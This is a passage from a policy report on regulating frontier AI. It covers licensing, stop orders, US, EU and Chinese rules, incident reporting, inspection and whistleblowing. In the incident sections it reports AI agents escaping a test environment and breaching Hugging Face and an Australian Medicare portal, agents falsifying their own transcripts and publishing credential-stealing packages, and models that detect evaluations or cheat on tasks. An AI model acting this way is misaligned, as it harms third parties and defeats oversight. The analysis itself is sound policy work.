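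A better test would help persuade the official, though lecturing them about the benefits of innovation may not. If the test caught about 91 percent or more of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, a model that passed would have less than a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, and even this official would approve it.

### What drug approval adds

Much of the research on cautious regulators concerns medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since then, and argued that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and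 that many of the missing drugs might have been worthless. The explanation for excessive caution is still persuasive, and is the same as for nuclear regulators. Patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it could have saved them, so few people blame officials for the delay.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat later tried to calculate how cautious the FDA should be by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using data on the death and disability each disease causes. The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They found that the best figure was between about 24 and 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, and below 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The FDA's uniform standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic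 cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. An AI regulator that applied one threshold to every model could make both errors, because a chemistry model that thousands of laboratories need justifies more risk than a slightly better chatbot.

The size of the bias also depends on who opposes delay. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient groups and more press coverage. Delay in AI has even more powerful opponents, since developers can complain to the president. An AI official may therefore feel less pressure to refuse than a drug official does, or may even feel pressure to approve.

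Critics of the industry reply that companies err in the opposite direction. In the invented example, a developer that received the full 10 from a release but would bear only 50 of the loss from a disaster would accept a risk of up to 10/60, or about 17 percent, so it would release even the models that failed the test. In September 2026, a coalition argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), that leading companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The coalition asked for binding standards set by government rather than by the companies. The incidents it refers to show that developers expose outsiders to risk, but they don't show what share of releases were mistakes.

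Officials can be too cautious and companies too reckless at the same time, so the practical question is which error does more harm. With the numbers above, refusing every model leaves society 4.86 per model worse off than the best policy, and releasing every model leaves it 14.86 worse off. If only 0.2 percent of models were dangerous, the losses would be 8.6 per model from refusing everything and 0.6 from releasing everything. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about how common dangerous models are, and nobody has measured that well.

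### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

The US government's main arrangement for new models comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which also gave the NSA its classified threshold. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers can ask whether a model in progress counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. These partners get early access so they can find and fix flaws in important computer systems.

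The 30-day review period was a compromise. An earlier draft reportedly had developers sharing models for up to 90 days before release, but the White House pulled it on 21 May after President Trump worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Short deadlines have risks. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of their data. But a 30-day limit at least prevents an overcautious official from delaying a model's release for a year.

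The framework gives the government no formal power to stop a release. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance", and its closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce in court against the government. Because there is no formal refusal, there is no standard of evidence for one and no decision to appeal.

Developers still have reasons to take part. Arnold & Porter point out that the order mentions no consequences for staying out, so agencies could create some. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expected that companies that declined might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Law firms that advise such companies made these predictions within days or weeks of the order, but the predictions match how governments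 usually encourage voluntary cooperation.

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy then sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's complaint, which refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The reasons for keeping test questions secret do not justify hiding how long a review takes, who makes the decision, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

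### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took both offline by the end of that week to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). An order that names only foreigners can lead a company to withdraw a model from everyone, because an online service has no quick way to check every customer's citizenship.

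Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The government had shown that it could stop a leading model within days, using a law that Congress had written for other purposes. The disclaimer in the executive order did not prevent this, because it covers only what its own section of the order authorises.

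Published accounts differ on the reasons for the US controls on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says that Commerce had never explained the controls, and that the restrictions began after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Both accounts could be true, since officials may tell a reporter something they leave out of a formal notice to the company.

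Even if the first account is right, a bypass is weak evidence by itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found a bypass for every system it had tested. Suppose that, in the invented example, testers could bypass the safeguards of 95 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones. Finding a bypass would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. The bypass would be much stronger evidence if officials had shown that it was easy and led to serious help with an attack, but they published no such finding.

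A company in Anthropic's position also has little chance of a useful appeal. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

This episode makes the charge of de facto licensing much more plausible. Releasing a model without permission is legal under the US framework, whereas it would be an offence in a lawful licensing system, but after June 2026 developers may be afraid to do it. Conner calls the framework itself "de facto" licensing, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford of the newsletter Transformer describe the administration's current approach as licensing in all but name. The order's defenders can point to its wording, and nobody has documented a case in which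 officials punished a developer for refusing review. But if the critics are right, developers bear the main burden of a licence, having to satisfy officials before release, without the usual protections. Applicants for a drug licence, for example, can read the standard, and the FDA must give reasons for a refusal.

### The September accord and the SI Force

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that Trump has called "morally binding", Stan reported. The word "morally" implies that a company that broke its promise would face criticism and presidential anger, but no penalty for the breach itself.

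The SI Force was set up the following month to make the accord more definite. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and, with the national cyber director, runs a working group on the accord. The task force has no power of its own to halt a model. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. It has commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

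The task force has since set deadlines under the accord, including 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors. If a developer missed that deadline, the task force would have to ask a member's own agency to act, and the agency would need a law that applied. Export controls can restrict a dangerous model, but they are poorly suited to enforcing a deadline for hiring auditors. The arrangement's main advantage is speed, since Congress would have taken much longer to agree on these requirements.

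### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier models that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and in what happens if officials don't make a decision.

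| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, and can issue emergency orders | The regulator can withhold approval | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
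| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | A Democratic senator | A Democrat in the House |

The independent verification organisations in two of the bills are private bodies that the government authorises to check developers' safety work.

MONITOR is the clearest case of licensing. A developer cannot release a model without approval, so it bears the burden of proof and any losses from delay. SAFE would set a standard that developers must meet and give the Commerce secretary an emergency power to block particular models. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

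SAFE would also give CAISI powers beyond release, letting it require developers to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A power over release alone would not cover a developer that used AI to build ever stronger models without releasing them.

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on stop orders. Its July version would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, so less evidence would be needed at the start.

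The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a lower bar for an "imminent" catastrophic risk than the word suggests. The bill defines it as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definitions don't require the disaster to be likely. A 14 percent chance could well count as material, although a court might disagree.

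The same text defines acceptable safety in almost the same terms as the invented example. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Private verifiers would apply this test when they assess the largest developers. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fail the test, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate fix. The text includes no similar penalty for rejecting a safe model, so the fear of blame that makes drug officials cautious could also affect verifiers, although their wish to keep customers would encourage them to approve models.

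The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. A model trained with fewer calculations would remain outside the emergency power even if it became just as dangerous two years later.

Supporters see restraint as the bill's main virtue. A post on Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for drawing on the industry's specialists and having Commerce step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, on the more practical ground that the tests do not exist yet. The lack of tests is a serious objection to any strict approval scheme, because an official who cannot tell safe models from dangerous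 ones can only refuse nearly everything or approve nearly everything. But poor tests also undermine stop orders, because the secretary would have little evidence for a finding.

The FRONTIER bill also lets the US attorney general or a state's attorney general seek a court order against a model's deployment once a verifier has judged the model too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner article. The developer gets a hearing before an independent judge, but the government has to prove its case, perhaps while the model is already in use. An order from the Commerce secretary is faster, and any court review comes afterwards. Under general US law, a company can usually ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final order as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. A full ruling takes months, and a model may lead the market for only a few months, so a judge's early decision on whether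 to pause the order can matter more than the final ruling. SAFE's sponsors promise due process alongside civil penalties and an emergency power limited to serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Other members of Congress have proposed stronger powers or narrower ones. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme. A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but only in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

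Developers are drafting laws too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a leaked proposal from Anthropic was weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A new statute can do this by replacing a broad, vague power with a narrow one. But a company that lost two products to an unexplained order has a legitimate reason to want clearer limits.

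### The EU: a stop order in four steps

The EU AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without approval. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will, but the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model poses, and keep documents that show how it has done so.

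If the AI Office suspects a problem, it may first hold what the law calls a structured dialogue with the company. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

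Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate". It can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. Oddly, the article does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, though the EU's general principle of proportionality would make it hard to withdraw a model over a minor fault. If the developer offers a remedy in dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

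A developer that ignores a request under Article 93, refuses access to a model, or gives false information can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would risk €900 million. That is enough to make most companies comply, but one that expected to earn several billion euros from a model in Europe might be tempted to pay the fine.

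The Commission and the developer therefore share the burden of proof. The Commission needs grounds to order a withdrawal, but a developer that cannot document its safety work has broken the law, and officials can fine it without proving that the model is dangerous. This avoids a problem with the old American chemicals law, which required the agency to have some evidence before it could demand more.

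Companies also get more protection than they do under US export controls. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Going to court does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a company that wants its model back on sale in the meantime has to request a suspension separately. These safeguards slow the process. An investigation that went through all four steps could easily last longer than the model's time at the frontier, so the procedure is better at correcting a developer's habits than at preventing an imminent disaster.

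### China: registration before public launch

China comes closest to licensing, but its rules on generative AI are mainly concerned with services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since August 2023, they have required a security assessment and a registration for any such service offered to the public, which could include almost any chatbot. The rules describe the registration as filing, but in practice regulators have treated its completion as a condition for launching a major service.

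A developer tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can run further tests before passing the application to the national office. Under a 2024 technical document, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The limit on refusing questions it should answer is a useful idea for other countries, because it treats excessive caution as a fault.

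Most of the listed risks concern a model's output: political content that the state forbids, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of other people's rights. A model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt research and internal deployment as long as the developer doesn't offer the service to the public in mainland China. The rules can keep a chatbot from Chinese consumers, and the authorities can block foreign services that break them. But the registration process was not designed to catch a model that endangers people from inside the company.

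Chinese AI development has continued under the system. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative services by the end of March 2025, and applications built on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure. Developers whose services are refused can in principle ask for an administrative review or sue, but few would want to fight a regulator whose goodwill they need for their next product. The administration publishes lists of the services it has registered but not of those it has refused, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless ones it has kept from the public.

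## Information: how a regulator finds out what happens inside AI companies

The US Environmental Protection Agency can keep a new car off the market, a power as strong as any in the AI bills before Congress. Yet from the 2009 model year it approved about half a million Volkswagen diesels that broke its pollution limits. The agency relied on laboratory tests, and Volkswagen had written software that detected a test and turned up the pollution controls. The fraud began to come to light only after researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

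Poor information would also undo the approval scheme in the earlier invented example, where officials did best by releasing every model that passed a test. Suppose the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent, because developers submit a safer version than the one they use. Of the 200 dangerous models in every 10,000, 120 would then pass, along with 8,820 safe ones. A model that passed would have a 1.3 percent chance of being dangerous, above the 1 percent limit for release, so officials would do best to refuse every model.

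How well fines deter companies also depends on how likely officials are to discover violations. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could save €50 million by skipping a safeguard, and officials had a 5 percent chance of finding out. The EU's maximum fine of €900 million would then cost the company €45 million on average, less than it would save. Doubling the chance of discovery would deter the company as much as doubling the fine, and officials who discover the problem can also have it fixed.

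### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's account of which dangers it tests for and which results would make it add safeguards or delay a model. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2026). Outsiders can compare the frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of that size.

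A framework describes what a company plans to do, so someone still has to check what it does. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments start with broad principles and leave much of the detail to developers, who are best placed to improve safety practices. But it also recommended that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. In November 2026, campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding European duties still relied on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

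Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why companies might publish even poor results voluntarily. If everyone knows that all developers have tested their models, the developer with the best results will publish them. Officials will then assume that the silent developers did worse, so the best of the silent developers gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. This breaks down if a silent developer may not have run the test. A developer with bad results can then stay silent and be taken for one that never tested, and a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to test.

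The same problem affects the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to California. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a law requires companies to report their assessments but sets no minimum for them, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. If companies had to run particular tests, a regulator would learn much more when a company reported nothing.

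### Incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

A regulator can learn from incident reports about failures that nobody thought to test for. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required these reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once its duties begin in 2027.

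On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which had escaped from a closed environment while OpenAI tested their hacking ability internally. The agents ran on two models, one of which OpenAI had never meant to release.

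Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the state laws. All three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". They thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether an incident qualifies.

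The reports developers send to California need to include little more than the date and a brief account of what happened, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The state's emergency office has no power under SB 53 to demand a follow-up, and it cannot pass the report to other developers whose systems might fail in the same way.

European law barely covered the breach at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Bastians and Herbosch, explains that lawmakers wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI products in use and never adapted it for general-purpose models. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.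 The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

It was also unclear whether the duty to report applied, because the Act focuses on models on the EU market. OpenAI had released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this model's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, including the actions of the unreleased model, which did most of the damage. If the agents had run only on the unreleased model, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

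OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of "Substantive Enforcement"* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if the post came first, or if the office did not tell Parliament. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public library of software packages with hundreds of their own, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

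### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. But when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the agency that ran the portal didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

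| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

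If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the agency would have known by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. But a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery, which was the longest delay. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through records of billions of test and training runs, and a company that never looked would never have had to report anything. A regulator that requires prompt reports also needs someone on duty to read them. The government caused the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and staff then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

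### Better reporting rules

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that California base incident reporting on events a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or attacking a computer system, instead of on tests of harm and risk. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, and developers would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The state could compel testimony and examine the systems involved, and companies would have to keep evidence for five years.

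Some of this may soon become law. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His administration's November recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent testing both during training and before release (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four reporting triggers would apply even if no harm had occurred, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace: The FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

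If developers must report every near miss, the regulator may receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the important one. Companies may also avoid writing things down if a report can lead to a fine. American aviation eased this second problem in the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the programme now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a softer version for the AI Office, which could promise more trust and fewer sanctions to developers that report everything. This seems worthwhile for honest mistakes, but if it also covered reckless conduct, a company could take the risk and then avoid sanctions by reporting it.

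### Formal requests and subpoenas

A regulator with legal power to demand information depends less on what companies volunteer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies can be fined for incomplete answers as well as false ones.

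In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents at all. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, and had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

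Officials usually have to suspect something before they know what to ask, and the AI Office couldn't have requested the logs of a breach it hadn't heard of. Asking for the total number of incidents partly solves this, because the company must either disclose incidents officials don't know about or risk a fine for hiding them. But officials still see only what the company has recorded. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified their own transcripts, so even an honest company might hand over misleading records.

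The United States has no AI regulator with a similar power, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

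An FTC subpoena can reveal much more than a California incident report, because staff can ask follow-up questions and executives testify under oath. If a company refuses to comply, though, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Its consumer protection mandate also affects what it looks for. That mandate is well suited to cases about broken safety promises, but poorly suited to a dangerous model that a company uses only in-house and has never advertised.

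### Access to the model

Testers with access to a model can find out what it can do without relying on the developer's claims. But they see only one version at one time, usually one the developer chose. A body that tested only models headed for release would probably have missed the unreleased model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The model may also behave differently under test, as the Volkswagens did, even if nobody at the company intends it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could already distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Car regulators responded to the problem by also testing on real roads. An AI regulator could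 similarly compare test results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use, including use inside the company. The regulator would need access to the developer's logs as well as to the model.

### What experiments on inspection found

Inspectors who visit a company can check whether its practice matches its paperwork, but it is hard to show that their visits reduce harm. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents, so those workplaces look worse than others. Accident rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

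Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided both problems in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. The researchers matched 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. They counted injuries from insurance claims, because a company may keep better accident logs after an inspection, which would look like a rise in injuries.

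Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that it reduced jobs or sales, or put companies out of business. This is good evidence that even an occasional visit can change what a company does.

The result is less useful for predicting how much AI inspections would achieve. An inspector can see that a saw is missing a guard and knows how to fix it, but there is no agreed list of faults to look for in a frontier developer's testing. Injuries are also common enough to count. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected companies would need about 1,600 incidents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9.4 percent fall. There are only about six frontier developers, so no such experiment will be possible. Inspections might also reduce small incidents without changing the chance of a catastrophe.

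Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a more discouraging result in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, ran an experiment on 960 industrial plants, alongside a separate one on the plants' private auditors. The regulator inspected a random half of the plants about twice as often as the rest. These plants complied with pollution limits slightly more often, but their average pollution did not clearly fall.

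The extra visits probably did little because they went to plants at random. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator mostly used its harshest penalties on those plants. The researchers estimated that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

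The two studies are fairly consistent. California's inspectors also visited at random, but within industries the agency had already identified as dangerous. An AI regulator would have about six companies to inspect rather than hundreds, so it would have to decide which team, model or month to examine at each. Incident reports and tips could guide that choice. But Gujarat's officials knew from years of experience which plants were dirty, and a new AI regulator will have no such experience. It should probably make some visits at random at first, to learn where the problems are and to make it harder for officials to spare a favoured company.

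### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident. Most operating plants have at least two inspectors. They work at the plant every day, watch control room staff and maintenance crews, and read the plant's own reports of faults. The operator must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they oversee.

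A resident inspector sees how a company works when nobody is preparing for a visit, and hears about problems too small for a formal report. But inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. Congress's auditors found that resident inspectors had known of several warning signs, including acid deposits and filters that clogged unusually often, but had not recognised what they meant.

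Government evaluators under the SAFE AI bill would work inside AI companies in much the same way. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so an on-site evaluator might have asked beforehand how well the company had isolated the test environment, and could have told the government about the escape as soon as staff discovered it.

Evaluators placed at an AI company would learn little by walking around its office, because most of the work happens on computers. They would need access to test results, records of what each large computing job was for, and internal discussions of safety problems. That access would make them attractive targets for foreign spies, and their employer would have to protect whatever they copied. They would also need the expertise to recognise signs of a problem, which few people have. Placing five evaluators at each of six developers would take 30 people. The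 AI Office's whole evaluation unit had 36 when the Office's powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a company skipped a test or misled an inspector, and no other source is likely to reveal it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US regulator of financial markets. But of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

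Legal protection makes it safer for employees to speak up. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, called it a light-touch measure that gives governments access to vital information about risks. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, one for public complaints, and one for companies that build on general-purpose models.

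California's protection has gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal. Whistleblowers also struggle to stay anonymous when only a dozen people know about a test result. Companies can also use contracts to discourage disclosure. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the requirement.

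A regulator also has to follow up on the tips it receives. In 2010, federal bank examiners at Wells Fargo learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales targets. The scandal over millions of accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission did not become fully public until 2016. The examiners' agency reviewed its own files in 2017 and found no record that the examiners had investigated why there were so many complaints.

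## Staff and funding

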